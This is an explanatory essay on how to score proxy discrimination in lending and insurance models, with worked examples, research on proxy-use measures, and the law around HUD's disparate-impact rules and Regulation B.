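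In this case, less information does mean less disparity. Both rent records and short credit histories identify members of one group with certainty, but a rent record raises a person's predicted chance of repaying and a short history lowers it. When a lender deletes an input, the people it distinguished all get the same average prediction. This helps a group if it moves more of that group's members above the cutoff than below it. A measure of how well the input identifies the group has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether deleting the input helps the group.

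The second model might qualify as an alternative under HUD's current rule despite the 7% loss of profit, but probably not under an "equally effective" standard. If the people with short histories had repaid at exactly 80%, the lender would have broken even on approving them, and deletion would not have reduced profit.

Deleting the input would not help if another input, such as how long each applicant had held a US phone number, led a retrained model to reject the same 40 immigrants. The lender would have to retrain the model and count approvals to find out.

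An input can also be a biased measure of what the lender wants to know. Gillis imagines two racial groups with equal ability, where ability leads to higher income and fewer defaults. The lender sees only whether people attended college, and colleges have discriminated against minority applicants. Not attending is therefore weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower, but a race-blind model gives it the same weight for everyone and overstates minority borrowers' risk. Dropping college attendance would remove the resulting gap but lose information about ability. In Gillis's simulation, adding race as an input also made the groups' predicted risks more similar, because the model could then give college attendance a different weight for each group. Adding race gives the model full protected-class information, and Gillis doubts that it would be legal.

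Another reason to delete an input is that some people cannot supply it. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) studies a selective college that can require an entrance exam. Two groups of applicants are equally skilled, but grades and recommendation letters measure group B less precisely, perhaps because the college knows less about its schools. The college therefore keeps its estimates for group B close to the average, so few applicants from that group look exceptional enough to admit. An exam that measures both groups equally well lets the college identify group B's strongest applicants.

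Suppose the two groups are the same size, the college admits 10% of all students, and skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in grades and letters is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, and the exam's error is 1 for everyone. The college admits about 11% of group A and 9% of group B with the exam, and 15% of group A and 5% of group B without it.

That calculation assumes everyone can take the exam. If all of group A can take it but many members of group B cannot, for reasons unrelated to skill, requiring the exam excludes qualified people. With these numbers, dropping the exam increases group B's admissions only if fewer than about 39% of its members could have taken it.

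Requiring a test can keep out many capable applicants. Garg and colleagues cite research finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither exam. After the University of California, Berkeley dropped its requirement for the GRE, a graduate entrance exam, applications to doctoral programs from underrepresented minorities rose by 42%, while graduate applications overall rose by 19%. A lender creates the same kind of barrier if it requires a document that some applicants don't have, but it can avoid this by making the document optional, as the lender with rent records did.

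Garg and colleagues used application and transcript data from the University of Texas at Austin to simulate dropping the exam under different conditions. Dropping it improved academic merit, diversity and equal treatment of equally skilled students in some realistic cases, and worsened all three in others. The result depended on what the rest of the application revealed about skill and on who applied once the exam was no longer required.

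## Scores that count what the model does with the information

A score for how much a model's inputs reveal about a protected trait is the same for any two models with the same inputs, even if they approve different people. The natural fix is to look inside the model and measure proxy use, which is how much the model's output depends on that information.

### Associated with the trait and influential on the decision

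Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use by taking a model apart. A decision tree or formula consists of smaller calculations, such as "is this ZIP code on the list?", and each of these is a component. The analyst first measures how closely a component $P$ is associated with the protected trait $Z$:

$$\text{association} = \frac{I(P;Z)}{H(P,Z)}$$

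Here $I$ is the information that the component and the trait share, and $H$ is the total uncertainty about the pair. The association is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

To measure the component's influence, the analyst then picks two applicants at random and gives the first one the second one's value of the component, leaving everything else unchanged. The influence is the chance that this changes the decision about the first applicant.

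A model has proxy use if any component has an association of at least ε with the protected attribute and an influence of at least δ on the model's output. A person then judges whether each such component is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity. If a lender approves applicants from a list that evenly mixes mostly white and mostly Black ZIP codes, the model uses an input that reveals race. But whether a ZIP code is on the list is unrelated to race, so the model has no proxy use.

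The method can detect information that inputs carry only in combination. In the city divided by a river, neither home ownership nor location alone reveals group membership, but the lender combines them into a points total, a component with an association of 0.27 and an influence of 0.38.

It can also detect proxy use that doesn't show up in approval rates. Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that a bank offers loans to people in white ZIP codes who are keen to borrow and to people in Black ZIP codes who are not, so the Black applicants who get offers will probably decline them. If half of each group is keen, the bank makes offers to half of each, and the adverse impact ratio is 1. But the ZIP code component is a perfect proxy for race, and swapping it changes half of all decisions.

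The analyst needs the model's code to see such components. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four natural requirements. One is that using a perfect substitute for race counts as using race, and another is that a model whose inputs are unrelated to race does not use it. Their own definition therefore depends on the program's code, so two programs that make identical decisions can have different scores. They acknowledge that a determined adversary could evade the method and that it misses many weak proxies scattered through a model.

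They tried it on three small decision trees. The first predicted income from the Adult census data without gender as an input. Its first split used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Their automatic repair kept that split but replaced a later one, on education, with a constant. This greatly reduced the influence of relationship status.

The second tree reproduced New Haven's rule for promoting firefighters, the subject of *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Its overall association with minority status was 0.044, but the parts for lieutenants (0.051) and captains (0.060) both had higher values. Everyone who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was white, but combining the two ranks weakened the association. The third tree, trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, had an overall association with gender of only 0.005, while its first split, on joblessness, had 0.020. Both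 datasets are so small that differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### The version for linear regression

A linear regression has no natural parts, since its terms can be added in any order. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018), therefore allow a component to include any fraction of each term. If the model is $\hat Y = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$, a component is

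$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

The association of a component $P$ is the squared correlation between $P$ and the trait, and its influence is the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of $\hat Y$. An optimization program searches all possible fractions for the most influential component whose association exceeds a chosen threshold. The search took under a second in the paper's tests and doesn't require testing every subset of inputs.

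They first examined a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have access to the model, so they built a linear model to imitate it, which explained about 80% of the variation in its scores for 290,085 people. They found only weak proxies for race. When they treated gang membership as a justified input, every remaining component had an association below 0.033.

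In the second test, a model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 census inputs. The trait was the difference between the Black and white shares of the population. Its squared correlation was 0.48 with actual crime and 0.65 with the predictions, so the model exaggerated the association. The input most closely associated with the trait had an association of 0.73, but a component that combined 58 inputs reached 0.85. Reviewing inputs one at a time would therefore have understated the strongest proxy.

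But the linear version can miss large differences in approval rates. In the river city, both groups have the same average points total, and no weighted sum of the two inputs correlates with membership. Every component therefore has an association of 0, even though the lender approves 45% of one group and 5% of the other.

### Fitting with the trait and predicting without it

Another approach is to remove proxy use and see how much the predictions change. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose fitting a model with the protected trait, such as race, included, then giving everyone the same value of that trait when predicting. Including the trait in the regression keeps the other inputs from absorbing part of its effect.

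The method removes the proxy effects and predicts better than a model that drops every contentious input. Pope and Sydnor illustrate it with data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers to decide who receives reemployment services. As one remedy, Prince and Schwarcz similarly suggest that the law could require models to isolate the predictive power of permitted inputs.

The method works only if the model estimates the effect of race reliably. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tested this on US mortgage data and German credit data using the lasso, a type of regression that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. The weights on protected traits, and whether the lasso kept those traits at all, varied from one fitted model to the next. After neutralization, the models differed meaningfully in their outcomes and disparities. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics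 from credit decisions* (2021), an earlier summary of this research, reports that even a little noise in the data changed which inputs the lasso selected.

This instability is likely whenever inputs overlap. If race and a near-copy of race predict default equally well, the lasso may keep either one. Neutralizing race removes the effect if the lasso kept race, but changes nothing if it kept the copy, because the weight on race is then zero. Gillis also objects that a model built to predict does not necessarily estimate the true effect of each input. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis concludes that regulators should measure disparities in outcomes instead.

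### Measuring proxy discrimination in a price

*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) turns this neutralization into a score. Suppose an insurer's expected cost for a customer is $50, plus $100 times an input $X$ that is spread evenly from 0 to 1, plus $100 if the customer belongs to group 1. The insurer is not allowed to ask which group a customer belongs to. But $X$ is also the probability of belonging to group 1, so 80% of customers with $X = 0.8$ belong to it.

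A customer with $X = 0.8$ costs $230 if in group 1 and $130 if in group 0. An accurate insurer that cannot see group charges the average for such customers:

$$0.8 \times 230 + 0.2 \times 130 = \$210$$

Half of all customers belong to each group. A neutral price uses those shares for everyone, whatever their $X$:

$$0.5 \times 230 + 0.5 \times 130 = \$180$$

The extra $30 comes from guessing the customer's group. A customer with $X = 0.2$ pays $90 instead of the neutral $120 because they probably belong to group 0.

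The proxy discrimination score, PD, measures how far a set of prices is from the closest prices that avoid such guessing:

$$\text{PD} = \frac{\min_{c,v}\ \text{Var}\left(\text{price} - c - \sum_d v_d\,\mu(X,d)\right)}{\text{Var}(\text{price})}$$

Here $\mu(X,d)$ is the expected cost for someone with input $X$ in group $d$, and $c$ is a flat charge. The weights $v_d$ must be the same for every customer, be nonnegative and add up to at most 1. The ordinary price is $50 + 200X$ and the closest permitted price is $100 + 100X$. The difference between them has half the standard deviation of the ordinary price, so PD is ½² = 0.25.

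Lindholm and colleagues also compute a demographic unfairness score, the share of the variation in prices that group membership accounts for.

| Price | PD | Demographic unfairness | Gap in average price between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 100X (neutral) | 0 | 0.33 | $33 |
| 50 + 200X (ordinary) | 0.25 | 0.33 | $67 |
| 300X | 0.44 | 0.33 | $100 |

PD ranks these prices in the same order as the gap does, but this depends on the high-cost group also having high values of $X$. Suppose instead that the probability of belonging to group 1 falls from 87.5% at $X = 0$ to 12.5% at $X = 1$. The ordinary price is then $137.5 + 25X$, and the groups' average prices differ by about $6. The neutral price is still $100 + 100X$, and the gap is $25. Both prices have a PD of 0, even though neutralizing the price makes the gap about four times as large.

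They also tested the scores on a real motor-insurance portfolio with 41,608 claims and five ethnic groups. Removing all proxy discrimination reduced PD from 0.00277 to 0, but demographic unfairness fell only from 0.064 to 0.053. They warn that removing proxy discrimination may not reduce demographic unfairness on other data. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) had already called the relationship between proxy discrimination and the usual group fairness criteria puzzling.

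### Two scores applied to equally accurate models

The lender with rent records is a good test. Its two models each approved 120 loans, with the same default rate. The model that used only credit files approved twice as many people from group A as from group B, while the one that also used rent records approved equal numbers from each group on average.

Datta and colleagues set thresholds and do not rank models, but one can compare models by the strongest association among each model's components with an influence of at least 0.1. This is 0.07 for the first model, from the credit file, and 0.27 for the second, from the rent record. An association threshold of 0.1 would flag the second model, which has no disparity, and pass the first, which approves half as many people from group B.

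PD scores this pair correctly if the analyst treats predicted repayment as the price. Once the analyst knows an applicant's credit file and rent record, group adds nothing to the prediction of repayment, so the second model scores 0. The first model scores 0.63. But an analyst who had only credit files would give the first model a score of 0 too.

PD fails on another pair. Suppose a different lender has 100 applicants from each group and can approve either those with high incomes or those with long job tenure.

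| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 72 of 80 repay | 36 of 40 repay |
| Low income | 8 of 20 | 24 of 60 |
| Long tenure | 66 of 70 | 42 of 50 |
| Short tenure | 14 of 30 | 18 of 50 |

Either rule produces 120 loans, and 108 borrowers repay. Among people with the same income, both groups repay at the same rate, so inferring group would not improve the income model's predictions, and its PD is 0. Tenure explains less of the difference between the groups, so the tenure model captures some of the remaining difference by using tenure as a proxy for group. Its predictions differ by 50 percentage points between long and short tenure, but the difference is at most 48 points within either group. Its PD is (2/50)², or 0.0016.

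| | Credit file | Credit file and rent record | Income | Job tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Strongest component's association | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| PD | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |

Each score rates the model with the larger disparity as better in one of the two pairs. The tenure model's PD is tiny, but Lindholm and colleagues consider the motor insurer's PD of 0.00277 substantial.

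### Repeating the disparity or departing from it

The component score ranks income and tenure correctly because each of those models has only one component, which is the decision itself. Its association with group is then another way to express the gap in approval rates. With two groups, the version for linear models, applied to final decisions, is

$$\text{association} = \text{gap}^2 \times \frac{q(1-q)}{s(1-s)}$$

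where $q$ is one group's share of applicants and $s$ is the overall approval rate. Demographic unfairness is the same quantity. For the mortgage lender in the first example, it is 0.042 for the original model and 0.017 for the model with one input removed. Because both models approve 1,890 of the same 3,000 applicants, only the gap can change the score. The plaintiff already measured that gap at the first step of the case.

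This makes it hard to choose between models by their proxy use. A score that follows the association between decisions and group largely repeats the disparity, while one that departs from that association can favor the model with the larger disparity, as both scores did above. Even a score that follows the association can lose information. Demographic unfairness is 0.33 for all three insurance prices, although the gap ranges from $33 to $100.

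One could defend the score by using it only to break ties between models with the same disparity. That might reveal a scheme like the bank's unwanted loan offers, but a model with the same disparity as the current one is not a less discriminatory alternative. The score would have a better defense if proxy use predicted disparity among future applicants more reliably than past approval rates do, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

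### Explaining where a disparity comes from

Yeom and colleagues accept that a model's overall association with race measures group disparity, but they reply that the components can also show what causes the disparity and help people decide whether it is justified. In the Chicago model, for example, gang membership accounted for much of the proxy use, so debate could focus on whether that input was legitimate.

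Lindholm and colleagues similarly divide PD among inputs using Shapley values. In the motor portfolio, an input they keep confidential had the largest share. One of its values applied to 61% of the ethnic group with the highest claim rate, compared with 82% to 86% of each of the other groups. Two inputs had negative shares, which suggests that they reduced proxy discrimination and that deleting them could increase it.

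Courts sometimes examine components too. Yeom and colleagues cite *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that equal results at the end of a promotion process do not excuse a discriminatory test within it. But the test in *Teal* eliminated candidates by itself, so a court could compare pass rates. A component of a credit score usually has no pass rate of its own, because the model combines it with other components before anyone is rejected.

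The explanation can also mislead when components offset each other. In the model of community crime rates, one component had an association of 0.40 with race and could vary 14.5 times as much as the predictions because the rest of the model canceled most of it. Removing only that component would leave the rest of the model without its offset, so the component's size is a poor guide to how much the disparity would shrink.

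## What a score could do in litigation and compliance

A score that can't reliably rank two models might still have other uses. A regulator could set a cap on the score and protect every model below it from suit. A lender could use the score to find models worth testing, and a plaintiff could offer it as evidence that an input is a proxy for race.

### Ranking alternatives at the third step

The best argument for ranking models by a proxy score is that it looks less like racial balancing than counting approvals does. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said remedies should "eliminate racial disparities through race-neutral means" and warned about targets and quotas. A judge who would hesitate to order a lender to use whichever model approves more Black applicants might be willing to order it to use the model that relies less on proxies for race. A score might also seem fairer to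 a lender whose approvals looked bad one year by chance, since approvals partly depend on who happened to apply.

The third step concerns effects, and the lender with rent records had no disparity despite its higher information score. The wording of HUD's current rule favors relying on the approvals when they conflict with a score, and a court doesn't need the score when they agree.

For the unlucky year, an expert has a more direct remedy, which is to run the rival model on recent applications that neither side used for training and count whom it would approve. HUD's rule covers a practice's predictable effects as well as its past ones. HUD (2023) notes that lenders routinely run proposed policies on current data to check for disparate impact, and accepts such analysis from either side. The lender can answer that the rival would not work or would be an undue burden, but under HUD's reading,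 some extra cost is not enough to rule it out.

### HUD's safe harbor for models with clean inputs

Lenders want to know before they deploy a model whether someone can successfully sue over it. In August 2019 HUD proposed a defense that would often have let them find out. If a plaintiff blamed a model for a disparity, the defendant could list the model's main inputs and show that those inputs did not rely materially on "substitutes or close proxies for protected classes" and that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid objective. Two other versions covered models from a recognized third party that sets industry standards and models that a neutral expert had validated.

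HUD called each of these a "complete defense", so a lender could win without anyone asking whether a less discriminatory model existed. It justified the first version on grounds of causation, because a lender could take its model apart "piece-by-piece" and show that no input could have caused the disparity.

The argument for the defense was that it would provide legal certainty. Sidley's *Limitations on Using Disparate Impact Claims to Challenge Ordinary Business Practices* (2019) describes disparate-impact claims as "a cloud over development" of credit models, which the law firm expected to discriminate less than subjective human judgment. HUD also argued that models can extend credit to communities that lenders have neglected.

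The piece-by-piece reasoning fails in the city divided by a river, where the lender could defend home ownership and location one at a time. If the points total also predicted repayment, the lender would have a complete defense even though it approved 45% of one group and 5% of the other.

Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019) raised this objection in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, written on behalf of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. They cited COMPAS, a tool that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. It does not receive race as an input, and they suggested that its racial disparities might come from an interaction between inputs and from biased data samples. They also cited face-recognition systems that work badly on darker faces because developers trained them mostly on white men, a fault that no review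 of inputs would find. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the defense would end a lawsuit even when a model's outcomes were blatantly discriminatory.

HUD's explanation of the defense also differed from the text of the proposed rule. The text required a lender to rule out close proxies, but HUD wrote that a plaintiff could defeat the defense by showing that an input "is correlated with a protected class", which is true of nearly every input. In the rent-records example, the correlation between having a strong credit file and belonging to group A is 0.41. A strong credit file is probably not a close proxy, so the model that used only credit files would pass under the text, although it approved twice as many people from group A as from group B. It would fail under HUD's explanation. Adding rent records removed the disparity, but the lender could then have lost its defense under either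 reading, because everyone with a rent record belonged to group B.

HUD dropped the input-based defense from its final rule in 2020. CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and similar companies, reported in *HUD Issues Final Rule on Disparate Impact* (2020) that HUD had concluded it was "premature at this time to directly address algorithms". CDIA expected suits over scoring models to depend instead on whether a less discriminatory alternative could predict as well as the challenged model.

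The 2020 rule contained a different protection for models, the "outcome prediction" defense. It applied to policies meant to predict an outcome, and compared members of a protected class with "similarly situated individuals" outside it. The defense at least shifted the focus from a model's inputs to its results, and it left the plaintiff some room to offer an alternative. But the federal court in Massachusetts that blocked the rule knew of no judicial decision containing such a defense and called the rule's new defenses "perplexing".

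When HUD withdrew the 2020 rule in 2023, it rejected all safe harbors. It doubted its authority to create exemptions that Congress had not written, and it worried that the outcome-prediction defense would in practice exempt much of lending and insurance. Lenders could still justify their models at the second step. HUD's 2026 proposal to delete its disparate-impact rule would not create a safe harbor, but it would leave courts without the agency's reasons for refusing one.

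### Where to set the threshold

Rieke and colleagues objected that "close proxy" has no agreed statistical definition, so judges would have to decide what counts as one with help from experts who disagreed with each other. HUD had invited comments on whether to define terms such as "algorithmic model" and "material part", but its examples did not include "close proxy". In 2023 it declined to set a statistical threshold even for disparities, because challenged practices vary so much.

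One could choose a threshold based on what it guarantees. For a lender that approves 49% of Black applicants, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of about 12 percentage points. If the best predictor of race had an AUC above about 0.62, the lender's inputs would allow a larger gap. A threshold that ruled out a violation would therefore have to be about 0.62 or lower. The mortgage inputs that Gillis studied predicted age and marital status so well that they would fail such a threshold for those traits at any approval rate.

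A looser cap, such as Fagan's 5%, would let more models pass but would not guarantee anything about approvals. It would have to be justified by convention, like the four-fifths rule, which is itself only a warning sign. Under Regulation B, a credit-scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" may consider an applicant's age, but Rieke and colleagues note that meeting this standard did not protect the lender from disparate-impact claims.

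A score could have a similarly limited role as a trigger for further testing. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule for life insurers that put the testing steps in a sensible order. An insurer would first compare approvals and premiums across estimated racial groups, and would examine individual variables only if it found a large enough difference. The insurer would still have to test a model with clean inputs, and a suspicious input would not be enough to fail a model that treated the groups alike.

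### How to get under the threshold

A cap on the score gives firms a reason to look for a measurement method that produces a low one. If a lender tries every combination of four ways of predicting race, three date ranges and two ways of estimating who belongs to which race, it has 24 defensible scores and can report the lowest without changing any lending decision.

A review that tests inputs one at a time is even easier to defeat. Suppose a reviewer flags an applicant's district, which the lender codes as 0 or 1. The lender replaces it with two columns. The first holds the result of a coin toss for each applicant, also coded as 0 or 1, and the second records whether the district code matches the toss. Each column alone is noise and would pass any test, but a model can recover the district by comparing them. If the district carried 0.53 bits of information about race, the two columns together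 carry the same 0.53 bits.

A court that discovered the coin toss would have excellent evidence of intent. But ordinary data processing can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect, for instance when software splits a ZIP code into digits. A joint prediction test would catch both if its predictor could combine the columns.

Approval counts are harder to manipulate, though an employer can interview people it will not hire and a bank can make offers it expects people to decline. Plaintiffs can also search through many groups and subgroups until one score is high. A court could limit selective scoring by either side by fixing the population, the protected trait and the method before anyone computes a score. Fagan's contest already provides part of this protection because neither side sees the test data in advance.

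### Finding models worth testing

Inside a lender, a score has an easier job. It only has to suggest what to try, and the lender can then count approvals.

Lenders already review inputs, but mainly to avoid disparate treatment. Sharma, the Upstart researcher, says tests of inputs serve the same purpose. Upstart itself lends with such models, but Sharma's account agrees with what other lenders said in interviews for *The Fair Lending Model*.

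In a search for alternatives, the lender would use the same scores differently. An input that reveals a lot about race and adds little to accuracy is a good candidate for deletion. One that reveals a lot but also predicts well may be worth adjusting or supplementing. Because the scores don't show which group an input helps, the lender should also try adding inputs that would normally look suspicious, such as rent records. The danger is that a reviewer bans such an input and nobody ever tests it.

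The shortcut also saves little time when models are quick to train. With 30 inputs, a lender can delete each in turn, retrain the model 30 times and count approvals directly. A score becomes more useful as the number of inputs grows. The dataset in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* has 1,012 inputs, which form 511,566 pairs that a lender might delete.

The CFPB signaled in its 2026 rule that creditors may still analyze proxies and monitor outcomes by group for their own compliance and business purposes, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

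### Who has the data

A lender has the applications, inputs, model and repayment records, while outsiders usually have much less. Public federal mortgage data include applicants' race, income and loan decisions, but regulators withhold credit scores. A plaintiff can therefore estimate the gap in approval rates before suing but cannot compute a proxy score for the lender's inputs until a court orders disclosure.

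Outside mortgages, even the lender generally doesn't know applicants' race and has to estimate it. Rieke and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve twice considered letting other lenders collect it voluntarily. HUD's 2019 proposal, by contrast, stated that nothing in the rules encouraged firms to collect data on protected traits, and that nobody should draw an adverse inference if they didn't. Yet a lender claiming the input-based defense would have needed such data to show that its inputs were not close proxies.

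A lender that computes a score risks creating evidence against itself. Regulation B's self-test privilege covers information that a lender generates specially for the test, such as reports from mystery shoppers, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. Lenders often ask their lawyers to direct such analysis so that they can claim attorney-client privilege instead.

### What a high score proves about intent

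A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment has a better reason to offer a proxy score, because the claim depends partly on whether an input stands in for a protected trait. Under the 2026 version of Regulation B, that is the main remaining question about neutral inputs. The new official comment, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, applies the ban on credit discrimination to neutral criteria only to the extent that they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics.

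The plaintiff therefore has to prove both a connection and an intention. A score for inputs is only partial evidence of the connection, because it measures whether an input could serve as a proxy, not whether the model uses it as one. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that creditors who adopt neutral criteria as proxies still face claims of intentional discrimination, so the new rule does not bar every claim. But a model that reconstructs race during training would seem to fall outside such claims unless a person designed it to do so or kept using it for that purpose.

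A high score may prove little about intention, as *Feeney*, the case about Massachusetts's hiring preference for veterans, shows. At least 98% of the veterans were men, so veteran status would count as a proxy under Sharma's test, which sets a threshold of 95% for a group that makes up half the population. The legislature must have known whom the preference would help. The Supreme Court nevertheless found no intentional discrimination, because a plaintiff had to show that the state acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. The preference also disadvantaged the many men who were not veterans.

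*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) applied similar reasoning to a private employer. The company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights vested. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, even though pension status usually correlates with age. The result would be different if the employer targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older, even though the correlation would be the same.

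The Court in *Feeney* allowed that a policy's effect could itself reveal its purpose if no neutral explanation was plausible. That suggests it would be more useful for an expert to test whether an input predicts repayment among applicants of the same race than to measure how well it predicts race. In the earlier example, a short US credit history predicts default among immigrants, which gives the lender a neutral reason to consider it. An input that loses all its predictive power once the analyst accounts for race has no such explanation, but a training algorithm might still have selected it without anyone noticing.

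Evidence about alternatives can strengthen the inference. If a lender knows that an input closely tracks race and that a different input would predict default equally well at no extra cost, it will have difficulty explaining why it kept the first one. Fagan would treat this as enough to prove disparate treatment. Under *Feeney* it is better seen as circumstantial evidence, to weigh with the lender's emails, the timing of its decisions and its stated reasons. This gives lenders an incentive not to compute a score, because without one they can more easily say they didn't know.

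A lender with a genuine business purpose may still be discriminating intentionally. In *Two Types of Discrimination* (1998), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman distinguishes using a trait as a proxy for something else from caring about the trait itself. Suppose a lender adds an input because it tracks race, and wants to track race because race predicts default. Race is then a proxy for default, and the input is a proxy for race. The lender's ultimate aim is profit, but it still chose the input because it tracks race. Likewise, under HUD's 2013 rule, a business justification can defeat a disparate-impact claim but not a claim of intentional discrimination.

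A score could carry more weight under EU law, where a plaintiff can prove direct discrimination without proving a motive and the defendant usually cannot offer a business justification. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm discriminates directly when its inputs are inextricably linked to a protected trait and it uses that link when treating people differently. A measure of proxy capacity would help show the link, but showing that the algorithm uses it requires evidence about the model.

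The British case *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) illustrates how such a rule works. The council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that charging a 61-year-old man was sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. An American court applying *Feeney* to the same facts would have to ask about the council's purpose, unless it treated the pension age as an explicit sex-based rule.

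### Broader rules in the states

Several states restrict proxies without requiring intent, which Regulation B now requires. From January 1, 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, or from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". A rule that names one input is easy to follow, but it doesn't restrict the others, and in Gillis's mortgage data the others predicted race better than ZIP code did.

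California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected basis. They set no numerical threshold, so the parties in any case that depended on the definition would again dispute what counts as close.

In a 2024 circular letter on outside data and AI, New York's insurance regulator said it expects insurers to establish that a data source is not a proxy for a protected class in a way that produces unlawful discrimination. It also expects them to test for disproportionate effects and, if they find any, to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

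The Massachusetts settlement with the student-loan company Earnest is a rare example of state enforcement against a lending model. Earnest had to pay and to adopt a system for testing its models and governing their use. The input at issue was the default rate at an applicant's college. Under Regulation B's new wording, a challenge to that input would require proof that someone chose or used it in order to disadvantage Black or Hispanic applicants.

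### May a lender use race data to choose a model?

Computing a proxy score requires data or estimates about applicants' race, and so does counting approvals by race. The legal risk depends on how the lender uses that information. A lender might use it only to measure results, to choose between finished models, to train a model with a penalty for racial disparity, or as an input to the model. Credit law generally rules out using race as an input, but the law on the other uses is less settled.

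*Ricci v. DeStefano* is a limited obstacle, because New Haven already knew who had passed its exam when it discarded the results. The Supreme Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim relies on this distinction to argue that many ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment. A lender that replaces its model for future applicants takes nothing away from people who have already qualified.

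Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that even some uses of race inside a model may be lawful, such as using it to decide which other information is relevant. Black and colleagues defend the more modest practice of comparing whole models, and *Inclusive Communities* gives them some support. The Court wrote in that case that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing authority's attempt to solve a problem by race-neutral means.

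The federal government now emphasizes the opposite danger, that liability pushes organizations to make decisions based on race. In August 2026, two months after the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on employment, HUD applied similar reasoning to organizations that receive its funds. Relying on *Students for Fair Admissions*, the 2023 Harvard decision, HUD argued that such an organization has to pay for an impact analysis to learn its legal risk, and is then "coerced to proactively consider race" and perhaps to change the outcome. The CFPB's tolerance of voluntary monitoring is consistent with this, because the government objects to liability that forces a firm to act on what it finds.

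Appeals courts have not agreed on how to treat a neutral rule that an institution picks partly for its racial effects. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), an appeals court upheld a selective high school's new admissions policy, which reserved places for students from each middle school, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Asian American share of offers had fallen from 73% to 54% under the policy. The 2026 decision about ZIP codes and Philadelphia's selective schools was less favorable to the school district. Both defendants were public bodies, which the Constitution binds directly, while a private lender mainly has to comply with civil-rights statutes.

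Regulation B's new comment adds a risk for lenders because it covers an intention to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. A lender that adds rent records because they predict repayment has a strong defense. If the lender's files show that it added them because they identify members of group B and would raise that group's approvals, a plaintiff from group A could cite the comment against the lender. The lender would reply that rent records predict repayment for everyone who has them. Its defense would be stronger if it had compared complete models for accuracy and disparity and recorded the business reason for each input.

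A lender that chose the model with the lower proxy score would still face these objections. It would have sorted applicants by race to compute the score, and a court could ask why it wanted a low one. HUD also complains that the usual racial and ethnic categories are arbitrary, citing the Supreme Court's criticism that they are imprecise. That complaint applies as much to measuring how well a model's inputs predict those categories as it does to comparing approval rates.
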